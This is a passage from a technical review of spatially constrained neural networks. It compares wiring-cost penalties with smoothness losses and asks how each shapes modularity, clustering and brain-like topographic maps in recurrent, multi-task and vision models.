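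The fourth row is essentially the original seRNN, and it does no better than L1. Real positions seem to help, but the comparison is seriously weakened because all the networks had the same penalty strength, 0.3, although the terms differ greatly in size. In a network of 312 units with equal connections, communicability is about 0.006, so including it cuts the initial penalty to less than a hundredth of what it would otherwise be. The penalty may have been too strong for the networks without communicability to learn.

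Scale could also affect the comparison of positions. Shakiba and colleagues rescaled the neurons' coordinates to run from 0 to 1 along each axis, so no two neurons are more than 1.73 apart. If neighbours on the artificial grid were 1 apart, as on the original seRNN grid, most distances on that grid would be much longer and its penalty much stronger. The rescaling also changes the proportions of the tissue. Differences in penalty strength don't explain everything, since adding communicability to the real positions lowered accuracy on the one-choice task from 0.787 to 0.628. Still, the comparison would be much more convincing if each version used its best penalty strength.

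The starting weights had a larger effect than the positions. When Shakiba and colleagues derived the starting weights from correlations in the mouse neurons' activity, accuracy on the one-choice task with real positions and the full seRNN penalty rose from 0.628 to 0.917. The benefit didn't depend on matching these weights to the neurons' positions, since shuffling them made no significant difference.

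Their graph measures also show that brain-like wiring is only loosely related to performance. The seRNNs on the artificial grid were among the versions with a small-worldness of roughly 1.5 to 2.5, but they performed at chance on two of the three tasks, so the penalty can evidently produce the expected wiring in a network that has not learned the task. The version with the highest accuracy on the one-choice task (0.985) used starting weights from brain activity, real positions and the distribution-matching penalty of Rovný and colleagues. Its small-worldness was near that of a random network, and its modularity was much weaker than the 0.4 to 0.5 of the most modular versions.

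Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, used the distances between 100 regions in the left half of the human cortex. Their penalty depends on the pattern of the weights instead of the length of each connection:

penalty = 1 − r + Σ w²/100

Here r is the correlation between the recurrent weights and the closeness of the regions. Doubling all the weights leaves r unchanged, so the geometric part of this penalty favors stronger connections between nearby regions than between distant ones but doesn't push long connections to zero. The inputs reached only the 14 units in visual areas, and the outputs came only from 27 units in another network of regions. The task was to remember a stimulus and respond when it reappeared among three test stimuli.

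Networks with neither restriction reached 92% accuracy after about 4,000 rounds of training. Restricting the inputs and outputs reduced accuracy to 74% and lengthened training to about 21,000 rounds. Adding the spatial penalty left accuracy about the same, at 76%, but shortened training to about 12,000 rounds. A preference for nearby connections may have helped signals get from the visual units to the outputs, which isn't a problem in unrestricted networks.

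Beyh and colleagues then checked whether the five main patterns of activity in each network could account for brain activity in 100 people doing a different memory task. They scored each network by how many standard deviations it was above random patterns. Networks with the spatial penalty scored 5.5, and the other two kinds scored about 0. Rotating the map of regions before training, which kept the layout smooth but put regions in the wrong places, gave a score of 3.4. Smoothness therefore accounts for a good part of the match, and correct positions add to it.

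Positions can matter in this way because the inputs and outputs have fixed places. On the original seRNN grid, a mirror image of a trained network works equally well and has the same penalty, so the goal cluster can form on either side. Once the inputs enter at one end of the brain, the two sides are no longer interchangeable. Fixing the inputs and outputs is probably as important as the penalty for getting the same module in the same place in every trained copy.

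The wiring's resemblance to the brain's distances rose quickly early in training, while accuracy was still 0%, then fell as the networks learned the task. During this later stage, the strongest connections among the 59 units with no direct inputs or outputs became longer on average. These units formed denser local neighbourhoods but also spread their connections more evenly across modules. Béna and Goodman found that groups specialized only when very few connections joined them, so growing links between modules suggest that the modules are less likely to have separate functions, even if the network becomes more brain-like.

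## Whether clusters in space match clusters of function in networks trained on many tasks

A network trained on many tasks has more work to divide among modules than one trained on the one-choice task, because different groups of units could handle different groups of tasks. Much of this research uses a set of 20 short tasks that neuroscientists published in 2019 and modelled on experiments with monkeys and rodents.

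### Twenty tasks and a measure of selectivity

In each task, the network receives one or two directions, such as the direction a cloud of dots is moving, and must either output a direction or give no response. One input signals when to respond. Each task also has its own "rule" input, which identifies the task.

The tasks form five families. In three tasks, the network must respond towards the stimulus, and in another three, away from it. In five, it must judge which of two simultaneous stimuli is stronger, and in another five, it makes the same judgement about stimuli separated by a delay. In the last four, it must judge whether two stimuli match. Many tasks share steps, such as remembering a direction, so an efficient network could reuse the same units for several of them.

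Researchers group units by function using a measure called task variance. They run one task with many stimuli, measure how much a unit's activity varies across them at each moment, and average the result over time. After repeating this for every task, they divide each unit's values by its highest one. A clustering program then groups units whose values are similar across tasks.

Suppose a unit's output is max(0, stimulus + rule signal) and the stimulus can be 1, 2 or 3. If the rule signal is 0 in task A, the outputs are 1, 2 and 3, with a variance of 0.67. If the rule signal is −5 in task B, the output is always 0, so the variance is also 0. Clustering by variance would therefore group this unit with others selective for A. But a unit with a constant output of 4 in task B would also have zero variance there, even if the network's performance on B depended on that output.

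The neuroscientists who introduced the tasks also removed groups of units from an ordinary network whose units had no positions in space. Two of the tasks used the same stimuli but required the network to ignore different parts of them. Removing one group of units ruined performance on the first task but not the second, and removing another group did the reverse. Training on many tasks can thus produce functional modules without a spatial penalty.

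In networks trained on many tasks, the number of clusters depended much more on whether the units' output levelled off than on the strength of an L1 penalty. More than 80% of the networks whose units could keep increasing their output had over five clusters. About 80% of those whose units levelled off had two, the fewest the clustering program allowed.

### Similar units on a sheet

*Growing Brains* tested whether BIMT would bring the members of each cluster together in space. The network had 400 recurrent units on a 20 × 20 sheet, and its penalty was

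λ × (Σ|w| + A × Σ d|w|)

The left sum covers all the weights and biases, while the right sum covers only the connections among recurrent units. The distance d is the horizontal plus vertical distance on a sheet with sides of length 1. The printed formula for d divides the number of grid steps by 400 instead of 20. This is probably a misprint, because with 400 no distance could exceed 0.1, and the paper reports connections of length 0.6.

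With A = 1, as in the main example, a connection between opposite corners gets about 2.8 times the penalty of an equally strong one between neighbours, compared with a factor of 21 in the BIMT networks that learned formulas. Even with this milder penalty on length, most of the remaining connections were short. About 100 units stayed important, mostly in the middle of the sheet. Connection strength had a second, smaller peak around length 0.6, probably from links between clusters.

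Two measures tested whether units with similar task variance were close together. The first was the share of isolated neurons, which have no member of their own cluster among their eight neighbours. The second was average cluster size, which must refer to how widely a cluster's members are spread, since shuffling units can't change how many members it has.

If 100 units in a 10 × 10 block are randomly assigned to ten clusters of ten, a unit away from the edge has about a 45% chance of being isolated, meaning that none of its eight neighbors belongs to its cluster. No unit is isolated if every cluster is a compact patch.

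Compared with 10,000 random shuffles of each network's important units, only the BIMT network scored significantly lower than its shuffles on both measures. This result is informative because BIMT never directly rewards neighbours for responding alike. However, the shuffles do not show how much the layout would vary if the network were trained again.

On the sheet, BIMT also had a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than L1, whether sparsity meant fewer active units or less total wiring. BIMT penalizes length, so its advantage in wiring is unsurprising, and its advantage in active units is more interesting. But when the researchers arranged the units in a line, BIMT only matched L1 on that measure. Perhaps a line makes short wiring harder because each unit has fewer close neighbours.

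### Clusters without connections

The 20 tasks require little interaction between units. Khona, Chandra and colleagues (2022), in *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints*, also placed recurrent units on a sheet, but fixed the wiring in advance. Units could connect only within a distance d, and all other recurrent weights stayed at zero. When d was 0, each unit connected only to itself. Even this network learned the 20 tasks faster than a fully connected one and eventually performed just as well.

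A simplified version of such a unit follows the rule

new activity = w × old activity + input

If a unit's self-connection has a weight w of 0.5, 3% of an input remains after five steps. If w is 0.99, 95% remains, so the unit can retain a stimulus through a delay and add later inputs to it. After training, most self-connections had weights close to either 0 or 1. Removing the units with weights near 0 did not reduce performance, but removing those with weights near 1 reduced it to chance on every task except two that needed an immediate response and no memory.

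The units still formed 12 clusters by task variance, although no unit could communicate with another. Khona and colleagues traced the clusters to the inputs. Units with similar weights from the rule inputs tend to vary in the same tasks, as in the example with tasks A and B. Such clusters depend on correlations in the input, and *Growing Brains* warns that they could disappear if those correlations changed.

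The clusters can still be useful, because removing a unit that is silent throughout a task cannot harm that task, whether or not the unit is connected to others. But task variance alone can't show that a cluster is a circuit whose members work together.

The compact clusters in the BIMT network suggest that it used connections between units, even though the tasks could be solved without them. A self-connection has length zero, and the distance penalty ignores inputs and outputs. If the network had relied only on self-connections, every arrangement of its units would have had the same penalty, so the penalty would not have favored placing similar units together.

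### Eighty-four harder tasks

Khona and colleagues extended the original set of 20 tasks in two ways to create tasks that do need such connections. First, they made new versions of the 12 tasks that include a delay. In these, the correct direction shifts clockwise or anticlockwise by an amount that depends on the length of the delay, so the network has to keep track of time. This added 24 tasks. Second, they made two new versions of each original task in which the answer has to drift steadily in one direction or the other, which added another 40. The main experiments used these 84 tasks, including the original 20. Combining both changes gives another 48, for a total of 132.

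Networks with only self-connections stayed below 50% on the larger set, even with about six times as many units as the original tasks required. Networks with local wiring did much better. The table gives performance after 10,000 training steps, where 1 is perfect.

| Network | Recurrent units | Nonzero recurrent weights | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local wiring, distance up to 6 | 2,500 | 282,000 | 0.799 |
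| Local wiring, distance up to 10 | 2,500 | 792,000 | 0.815 |
| Fully connected | 676 | 457,000 | 0.69 |
| Fully connected | 2,500 | 6,250,000 | 0.71 |
| Best L1 network | 2,500 | 687,000 | 0.73 |

With local connections up to length 10, a signal could cross the 50 × 50 sheet from corner to corner in seven steps. But random wiring with the same number of incoming connections per unit usually performed almost as well as local wiring, so most of the benefit came from fixing a sparse set of connections before training. Locality added little to learning speed.

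*Growing Brains* repeated its BIMT experiment on the 84 tasks, with the units arranged in a line. Similar units were again closer together than in random shuffles, this time measured by the share of isolated neurons and the variance of positions within a cluster. BIMT's trade-off between accuracy and sparsity only matched L1's, as it had with 20 tasks on a line, so the shape of the layout may affect this trade-off more than the difficulty of the tasks does.

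The spatial result thus extends to tasks that require recurrent connections. *Growing Brains* shows that units active in similar tasks are close together, but it did not remove any clusters, so it does not show whether removing one would harm only those tasks. A useful test would remove a whole patch of the sheet, including any members of other clusters inside it, because someone using the map would want to remove whole patches. A good comparison would be to remove the scattered clusters of an L1 network. If that were equally selective, BIMT would have made the modules easier to find but no more separate.

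### When connected groups share the work

Béna and Goodman's results give some reason to doubt that the patches would have separate functions, because the longer connections in the BIMT network probably run between clusters.

When both of Béna and Goodman's modules received both digits, specialization depended mainly on module size and appeared when a single module was too small to recognize both. The units in *Growing Brains* also share their inputs. BIMT reduces the number of active units, which could lead them to specialize, but the 20 tasks may be too easy to require specialization.

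The arrangement of the outputs had a less obvious effect. In one design, each module produced its own answer and the network used the more confident one. One module's answers often dominated, so that module had to recognize both digits and became less specialized. Modules with a shared output specialized more. This is mildly encouraging for the BIMT networks, since all their recurrent units feed the same outputs.

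Specialization also changed during a single trial. With many connections between the modules, it collapsed as soon as they began to communicate. When the images were noisy, it kept falling, presumably because each new view gave the modules new information to exchange. If only one digit was visible, the module that normally handled the other digit began to specialize in the visible one. Task variance averages over a trial, so it can't reveal these changes, but switching a cluster off for only part of a trial could.

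Training a new output layer to read a module's activity can overstate what the module itself computes. In their earlier experiments, Béna and Goodman found that such a layer could recognize a digit very well from a module whose recurrent weights were random, because the module's activity still contained most of the original image and the output layer could recognize the digit itself. They therefore passed the activity through a bottleneck of five units, which could carry the identity of the digit but little of the image.

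### Modules that a map could miss

A search for modules in the direct connections between units can miss them. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* trained recurrent networks to average four separate groups of inputs over time. The weights among the 16 hidden units had a correlation of only 0.24 with the ideal pattern of four blocks. A map that added up all routes from inputs to outputs, including indirect ones, had a correlation of 0.99.

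The weights probably had more structure than the gap suggests. Hidden units, unlike inputs and outputs, have no fixed order because of permutation symmetry. Even four perfectly separate groups of hidden units would match the ideal pattern poorly if their members were scattered through the list. Sorting the units first would be a fairer test, and BIMT does a version of this during training.

Sorting can't help if a module is a pattern across units rather than a set of particular units. Suppose one unit carries a + b and another carries a − b, where a matters only for task A and b only for task B. Removing either unit damages both signals, but subtracting the units' average, which equals a, from both removes only task A's signal. For example, if a is 3 and b is 1, the units have the values 4 and 2, and subtracting 3 leaves 1 and −1, which preserves b.

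In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for such patterns in networks trained on 11 of the original cognitive tasks. They compared two tasks that share no steps: responding away from a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. They scored each pair of candidate parts, with higher scores for clearer double dissociations.

In networks whose units could keep increasing their output, 74% of units specialized in one of the two tasks, and removing groups of units gave a score of 0.59. In networks whose units' output levelled off, only 30% specialized and the score was 0.00. A program that searched for a better way to divide the units raised the score only to 0.08. But when Saha and colleagues let the program rotate the activity, as in the example with a and b, the score reached 0.37. A more flexible transformation raised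 it to 0.47.

These two tasks should be especially easy to separate, so other pairs may score lower. The result still shows a weakness of spatial maps, because only units have positions and a pattern spread across the whole network does not. Sparsity may help by discouraging mixtures, as Shi and colleagues' results suggest. Without such pressure, switching off any patch of the sheet could harm both tasks, even in a network that has separate parts for them.

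## Short connections versus similar neighbours: two kinds of spatial penalty

BIMT and seRNNs penalize long connections. Researchers train topographic models with a smoothness loss, which makes neighbouring units' responses or incoming weights similar. Either penalty may also have the other's effect, but only as a by-product. Designers of topographic models often describe the smoothness loss as a substitute for wiring cost. If it were a good substitute, evidence about one kind of penalty would largely apply to the other.

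### Similar responses

Lee and DiCarlo (2018), in *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography*, gave the units in one layer of an image classifier random positions on a sheet. For each pair of units, they set a target for how similar the responses should be at that distance, based on recordings from the macaque brain, and penalized departures from it. Lee, Margalit and colleagues (2020), in *Topographic deep artificial neural networks reproduce the hallmarks*, followed with networks that minimized "a proxy for neuronal wiring length". Their loss is

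absolute loss = average of |r − D| over all pairs of units, where D = 1/(distance + 1)

Here r is the correlation between two units' responses to the same set of images. It is 1 if the responses rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated.

Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, replaced this with 1 − corr(r, D), which only requires that the more similar pairs be the closer ones. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, a language model whose units have positions, halved it so that it runs from 0 to 1:

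relative loss = ½ × (1 − corr(r, D))

Take three units at positions 0, 1 and 2. Suppose r is 0.45 for the first and second units, 0.40 for the second and third, and 0.05 for the first and third. D is 1/2 for the two neighbouring pairs and 1/3 for the outer pair, so the correlation between similarity and closeness is 0.993 and the relative loss is about 0.003. If the second and third units swap positions, the most similar pair is now the farthest apart, the correlation drops to −0.60 and the loss rises to about 0.80.

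Correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 would give the same two losses, because doubling every r leaves corr(r, D) unchanged. But no three units could have these correlations, because two units that correlate with a third at 0.9 and 0.8 must have a correlation of at least 0.46 with each other.

The calculation does not use connections, so the losses would be the same whether the three units were strongly connected to one another or not connected at all.

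The absolute loss is 0.14 for the original arrangement and 0.22 after the exchange. If we shrink the line to a tenth of its length, D rises to 0.91 and 0.83. The absolute loss of the original arrangement rises to 0.58, although the order is the same, while its relative loss stays at 0.003. Training could then lower the absolute loss only by making all three units respond almost identically. Margalit and colleagues saw this happen in layers with small sheets, so they changed the formula.

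Both groups apply the relative loss only within neighbourhoods. In the layer that represents high-level visual cortex, Margalit and colleagues use neighbourhoods 31 millimetres wide on a sheet 70 millimetres wide. Rathi and colleagues place 784 units on a 28 × 28 grid and compare units within randomly chosen squares of at most 11 × 11. Two units on opposite sides of the sheet can therefore respond identically without penalty, so a network can have several separate patches that respond to the same thing.

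Margalit and colleagues also needed a good layout before training began. Their networks are convolutional, so units that respond to different parts of an image share the same weights, and a change that suits one unit's neighbours may not suit another's. They started from a trained network and swapped random pairs of units, undoing any swap that raised the smoothness loss. They tried 500 swaps in one neighbourhood before moving to another, and repeated this 10,000 times. Finally, they froze the positions, randomized the weights and retrained the network. BIMT uses similar swaps but evaluates them by how much wiring they save.

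### Similar weights

Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, introduced a smoothness loss that needs no responses. Their TopoLoss arranges a layer's units on a sheet that is as close to square as possible. For each input to the layer, the weights from that input to all the units form a map on the sheet. A program blurs every map by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and then enlarging it again. The loss compares each map with its blurred copy:

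TopoLoss = −(1/N) × Σ cos(Cᵢ, Cᵢ′)

Cᵢ is the map for input i, Cᵢ′ is its blurred copy and N is the number of maps. The cosine is 1 when two maps have the same pattern, whatever their overall magnitude, so the lowest possible loss is −1.

Suppose a row of six units has the weights 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 from a single input, and blurring replaces each group of three with its average. The blurred row is identical to the original, so TopoLoss is −1. If the weights alternate between 1 and −1, the averages are 1/3 and −1/3, and the loss is only −0.33. Six equal weights also give a loss of −1. A layer of identical units would therefore minimise TopoLoss, and only the task prevents the network from learning one. The relative loss doesn't reward such a layer, because it requires similarity to fall with distance.

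Deb and colleagues took the idea for TopoLoss from synaptic pruning, in which a developing brain removes many of its early connections. But as they point out, TopoLoss doesn't remove any weights. It doesn't shrink them either, since cosine similarity doesn't depend on their overall size.

*Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) uses the name TopoLoss for a different formula, the sum of ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² over adjacent units, where wᵢ is unit i's list of incoming weights. Halving all the weights cuts this sum to a quarter but leaves the cosine version unchanged. So a network can lower the sum just by shrinking its weights, and results for one version may not hold for the other.

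Similar weights are a stricter requirement than similar responses. If two inputs always have the same value, a unit that uses only the first can respond identically to a unit that uses only the second, even though their weights are completely different. In *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs Through Weight Similarity*, Truong and Hasson (2025) compared a loss that rewards similar weights in immediate neighbours with one that rewards similar responses in immediate neighbours. They applied each loss to an 11 × 11 sheet of units in small image classifiers, training ten networks at each of six strengths. Units with similar responses ended up closer together under the weight loss than under the response loss.

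### Why smoothness might save wire

Lee and DiCarlo reasoned that the more alike two neurons' responses are, the closer together they should be to keep wiring costs low. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) still uses this idea, describing its smoothness loss as a "differentiable proxy" for minimizing wiring cost. Gradient descent can also minimize wiring cost directly, as it does in BIMT, so differentiability alone can't be the reason for using a proxy. Margalit and colleagues give a better reason, that the shared weights of convolutional networks make a direct penalty awkward. Their networks also have no connections within a layer for such a penalty to shorten.

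The argument assumes that similar units exchange more signals with each other than with dissimilar ones, or at least exchange signals with the same places. It also assumes that placing similar units near each other saves more wire than it adds elsewhere, including in connections to other layers.

Neuroscientists who derived cortical maps by minimizing wire length had to state which neurons they assumed were connected. Neurons in visual cortex prefer edges at particular angles, and in many mammals the preferred angle changes smoothly across the surface, except at "pinwheels", where all the angles meet, and at sudden breaks. Koulakov and Chklovskii (2001), in *Orientation preference patterns in mammalian visual cortex*, found that these irregularities shorten the wiring under some connection rules. According to *Topographic Independent Component Analysis reveals random scrambling of orientation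 in visual space*, minimizing wire length produces realistic maps when the model imposes connections between cells with very similar preferences. *Visual cortical areas of the mouse* explains that minimizing wire length predicts a random mixture of preferences if connections ignore preference. Mice have such a mixture, although some of their similarly tuned neurons interact.

Similar responses are also weak evidence of a connection. Truong and Hasson note that correlated firing in the cortex probably comes mostly from shared inputs rather than direct connections between the cells.

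The two goals can diverge sharply, as in a network of four units. Unit A and its duplicate A′ carry the same signal, which takes positive and negative values equally often. Unit B receives A's signal and outputs its absolute value, and B′ does the same with the signal from A′. The correlation is 1 between A and A′, 1 between B and B′, and 0 between either A unit and either B unit. The only connections, each with a weight of 1, run from A to B and from A′ to B′, so every connection joins two uncorrelated units.

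| Order on a line | Relative loss | Wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
| A, A′, B, B′ | 0.16 | 4 |
| A, B, B′, A′ | 0.60 | 2 |

The smoother order needs twice as much wire. The same conflict can arise when similar units connect to different places. In the earlier example with two inputs of equal value, y₁ and y₂ always respond identically, but the wiring cost is lowest, at 0.2, when they are at opposite ends of the line. Moving both to the middle would bring them together but raise the cost to 1.2.

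The argument works better when similar units share inputs that come from one place, since each unit then needs less wire if it is near that place. This helps explain why Jacobs and Jordan's length penalty also gave neighbours similar responses. But it shows only that short wiring can make neighbours alike, while the claim about smoothness depends on the reverse, that making neighbours alike shortens the wiring.

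### Measuring the wire

Margalit and colleagues tested the claim with "virtual fibres" between adjacent layers. For each image, they found the most active units in both layers (the top 1% in layers that represent high-level visual cortex). They added fibre starting points to the first layer one by one until its active units were, on average, within 10 millimetres of the nearest starting point. They then placed the same number of endpoints among the second layer's active units and paired them with the starting points to keep the total fibre length low. Each layer has its own sheet, so they assumed the two sheets lay side by side and averaged the results over the four ways of joining them.

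The fibres became shorter as the weight of the smoothness loss increased. At the weight that gave the most brain-like maps, they were shorter than in networks trained with the absolute loss. Accuracy at naming objects fell as the fibres shortened, from 48.5% without the smoothness loss to 43.9% at that weight.

This measurement doesn't use the network's weights, and clustering the active units reduces the number of fibres almost automatically. On a sheet 70 millimetres wide, evenly scattered units would need about eight fibres, but units that all lie within 14 millimetres of one point need only one. If each fibre is about 70 millimetres long, the total length drops from roughly 560 millimetres to 70, even if the connections haven't changed.

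That could still matter in a brain, where many axons can travel together in a bundle. Margalit and colleagues call the saving indirect and suggest that brains might also shorten long fibres by following a local rule of this kind. The measurement supports that as a hypothesis about brains, but it doesn't show that the trained network's connections are short.

Researchers can test wiring efficiency directly by measuring the connections. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) does this for a fly by multiplying the distance between each pair of connected neurons by the number of synapses that join them and adding up the results. For an artificial network, researchers could calculate the wiring cost and place it on a scale from the lowest to the highest possible for that network. Mészáros and colleagues made this kind of comparison for their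 speech networks and found that strong length penalties made the wiring particularly efficient. The same calculation for a topographic model would show whether smoothness also makes wiring efficient, provided the model's layers had meaningful positions relative to one another.

### A different layout for every layer

TopoLM's layers have no such positions. Rathi and colleagues shuffled the units of each layer into a different random layout before training, then kept the layouts fixed. Their model is a transformer, whose residual connections link matching units in successive layers. When they trained a version with the same layout in every layer, the same pattern of clusters appeared throughout the network. Passing this pattern from layer to layer satisfied the smoothness loss, but Rathi and colleagues wanted each layer to learn its own map.

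A wiring penalty would encourage passing the pattern along, because a signal can then go straight from one layer to the same place in the next. With shuffled layouts, matching units in successive layers are on average about 15 grid steps apart, roughly half the width of the sheet. Training can't move the units, and the smoothness loss contains no distances between layers, so the loss doesn't encourage shorter wiring between layers. Units within a layer aren't connected to each other, so there is no wiring there to shorten.

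TopoLM still forms clusters that prefer nouns or verbs, so a smoothness penalty can organize a sheet without shortening any wiring. Its virtual fibres might well become shorter too, because their length depends on how clustered the active units are, not on whether the layouts match.

The multimodal model from 2026 puts the layers for vision, sound and language on one shared sheet. This gives every pair of units a defined distance, so researchers could calculate a wiring cost across layers, but the smoothness loss still depends only on responses.

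### Borders and copies

A wiring penalty allows borders between groups of units, because two neighbouring units with nothing in common add nothing to it if they aren't connected. Short wiring doesn't guarantee a border, since the ring of 100 units has short connections and no border, but when a task has separable parts, the penalty can remove the connections between them.

Smoothness losses penalise borders. Suppose eight units in a row are divided into two blocks of four, where units in the same block respond identically and the two blocks are unrelated. This clear division has a relative loss of 0.16. If the correlations instead fall gradually with distance, so that r equals D for every pair, the loss is 0 and there is no border. Borders can still form if they improve task performance enough to outweigh the smoothness loss.

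The two penalties also affect duplicate units differently. We can copy a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both units without changing what the network computes. Copying doubles the incoming wiring, so a wiring penalty discourages it, whereas a smoothness loss tends to encourage it if the two units are neighbours.

Effective dimensionality measures this redundancy. It is roughly the number of independent patterns in a layer's activity:

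effective dimensionality = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance of the activity along one of its independent directions. Ten unrelated units with equal variance score 10, and five pairs of identical units score 5. In the high-level visual layer of Margalit and colleagues' networks, the score fell from 27.8 without the smoothness loss to 13.2 with it. Deb and colleagues found that in both vision and language models, dimensionality fell as smoothness rose but was not significantly related to accuracy.

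Deb and colleagues also found that deleting the smallest weights reduced performance less in TopoLoss networks than in ordinary ones, which they interpret as a sign of sparser weights. Redundancy could produce the same result, because a unit's neighbours can make up for a lost connection. Shi and colleagues' sparsity penalty, by contrast, reduced the number of weights each rule needed.

Scattered duplicates make it harder to switch off one ability. A smoothness loss makes the duplicates more likely to be in the same patch, where a single cut could remove them all. But the cut would have to pass through units that gradually change from one role to another, so its edge would be partly arbitrary.

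## Topographic models of vision

Researchers have used both wiring costs and smoothness losses to model the visual system, and can check the results against detailed maps of the brain. Primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, has a smooth map of preferred edge orientations, with pinwheels. A later region, called inferotemporal cortex (IT) in macaques and ventral temporal cortex in humans, contains patches of neurons that respond most strongly to faces, bodies, places or written words.

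The patches are in similar places in different people, which fits the idea that a separate module evolved for each category. But macaques raised without seeing faces don't develop face patches, and word patches appear only in people who have learned to read. Researchers use the models to test whether patches can arise from a general rule about connections or neighbours in a network that learns from pictures.

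### A wiring cost and excitatory connections

Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2022), in *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex*, penalized wiring directly. Their interactive topographic network starts with an ordinary image classifier, already trained on faces, objects and scenes without a spatial penalty. The classifier's output goes to three further areas that represent IT. Each area has one 32 × 32 sheet of excitatory units, whose outgoing connections all raise the activity of other units, and one 32 × 32 sheet of inhibitory units, whose outgoing connections all lower it. Only excitatory units send signals to the next area.

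The penalty is a variant of the wiring cost:

penalty = Σ D² × w²/(1 + w²)

D is the distance between two units on a sheet with sides of length 1. Doubling a connection's length quadruples its penalty, while raising its weight from 1 to 10 less than doubles it. A connection between opposite corners of the sheet gets about 1,900 times the penalty of an equally strong one between neighbouring units, compared with 2.8 times in *Growing Brains*. A connection to the same place in the next area has zero length and no penalty, so the patches for each category roughly line up from one area to the next.

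After training on 100 categories each of faces, objects and scenes, the network correctly identified 86.4% of faces, 81.8% of objects and 65.9% of scenes. It had developed patches of units selective for each of the three. Excitatory and inhibitory units at the same location also responded similarly, as neurons in a column of cortex do.

Removing the penalty restores permutation symmetry. When Blauch and colleagues trained the network without the penalty, the matching columns of excitatory and inhibitory units disappeared. Patches emerged gradually as the penalty increased. Raising it tenfold reduced the wiring cost by a factor of about 17 but lowered accuracy by only about 0.4% in relative terms.

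Some of that saving came from shrinking weights that were already weak. When the researchers kept only the strongest 1% of connections, the average squared length fell only until the penalty strength reached about 0.1, then levelled off and rose.

The wiring cost was necessary but not sufficient for the maps. Blauch and colleagues trained seven versions of the network, varying whether it had separate inhibitory units, excitatory-only connections between areas, and learned connections within areas. For each version, they chose the penalty strength that produced the most orderly map. The maps were weak when the network had neither separate inhibitory units nor excitatory-only connections between areas. Separating excitatory and inhibitory units strengthened them somewhat. Making all connections between areas excitatory produced maps as strong as those of the full model, even without separate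 inhibitory units or learned connections within areas.

Short connections give neighbouring units the same inputs, but the neighbours respond alike only if they also use those inputs in similar ways, which excitatory connections make much more likely. Suppose two neighbouring units both receive signals from p and q, which are equally close, vary by the same amount and are uncorrelated. If the units compute p + 2q and 2p + q, their responses have a correlation of 0.8. If the second unit computes 2p − q instead, the correlation is 0, but the penalty is the same because it ignores the signs of the weights.

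*Growing Brains* found clusters of similar units with a length penalty and no restriction on signs. The form of the penalty may be the reason, but its network and Blauch and colleagues' differ in too many other ways to tell. For small weights, Blauch and colleagues' penalty behaves like a penalty on squared weights, which leaves many weak connections in place, while BIMT removes them.

The experiments also provide evidence that orderly maps save wire, since the versions with clear patches had the lowest wiring cost at the same penalty strength. This evidence is more direct than that from the virtual fibres of Margalit and colleagues because it comes from the network's own connections. However, it applies only to the three added areas, and much of the visual processing happens in the classifier that supplies their input.

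### One rule for early and late areas

Margalit and colleagues wanted a single model to reproduce both orientation maps and category patches. They trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, without labels to give similar responses to two altered copies of the same picture and different responses to different pictures. They applied the smoothness loss to every layer with a sheet, where units that respond to nearby parts of the image started close together. They then compared an early layer with macaque V1 and a late one with ventral temporal cortex in eight people.

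The table gives ranges across differently initialized networks. In the last row, the brain's score is the agreement between different people and hemispheres.

| Measure | Brain | With smoothness loss | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of orientation map | 0.68 | 0.64–0.83 | 0.28–0.39 |
| Pinwheel density | about 3.1 | 2.0–2.3 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Units sharply tuned to orientation | 45% | 20–31% | 35–50% |
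| Smoothness of spatial-frequency map | 0.53 | 0.38–0.54 | 0.23–0.36 |
| Similarity to human category responses | 0.72–0.75 | 0.69–0.73 | 0.65–0.68 |

The smoothness loss improved the maps, but the network trained with it had fewer units with sharp orientation tuning than either the macaque or the network trained without it. In the last row, most of the agreement with human responses to categories was present without any spatial training, and smoothness added a little.

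A loss that rewards smoothness is expected to produce smooth maps, so the number and size of the patches are a better test. The patches did not differ significantly in number or size from those in the human brain. A version of Blauch and colleagues' network trained on the same pictures had more than twice as many patches as the human brain does. This comparison is somewhat unfair to that network because its main version also learned to recognize individual faces and scenes.

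Margalit and colleagues also scored how often preferences for two categories occurred in the same places, where 0.5 means no relationship. Faces and bodies scored 0.63 to 0.71 in the model and 0.66 to 0.72 in people. Faces and places scored 0.14 to 0.26 in the model but 0.40 to 0.45 in people, so they were much more separate in the model than in the brain. The model also had patches for objects, which were absent from the human data, and a large central place patch with face patches on either side, an arrangement not found in people.

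The researchers set the weight of the smoothness loss to 0.25 partly because the model then matched the brain well on these measures, so the individual matches are weaker as predictions. However, most of the measures came closest to the brain at weights between 0.1 and 0.25, and adjusting a single number didn't guarantee that they would agree so closely.

The training task mattered as much as the spatial rule. When the network learned from category labels instead, with the same smoothness loss at the same weight, the orientation map was only slightly less smooth, but the face patches disappeared. Training on noise or simple artificial patterns also produced V1-like maps without realistic category maps. Orientation maps are evidently easier to reproduce than patches, so reproducing only orientation maps is weak evidence for a model.

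Sander and Hasson (2026) likewise found, in *Similar Accuracy but Different Topographies under Cross-Entropy and Contrastive Learning*, that training with labels and training by comparing examples led to different maps at similar accuracy, so a spatial penalty alone doesn't determine the map.

### Different weights at every place

Convolutional networks share weights across the image. This makes learning efficient, but neurons can't copy their connections across the cortex, and sharing weights prevents a network from using different detectors at the centre and edge of an image.

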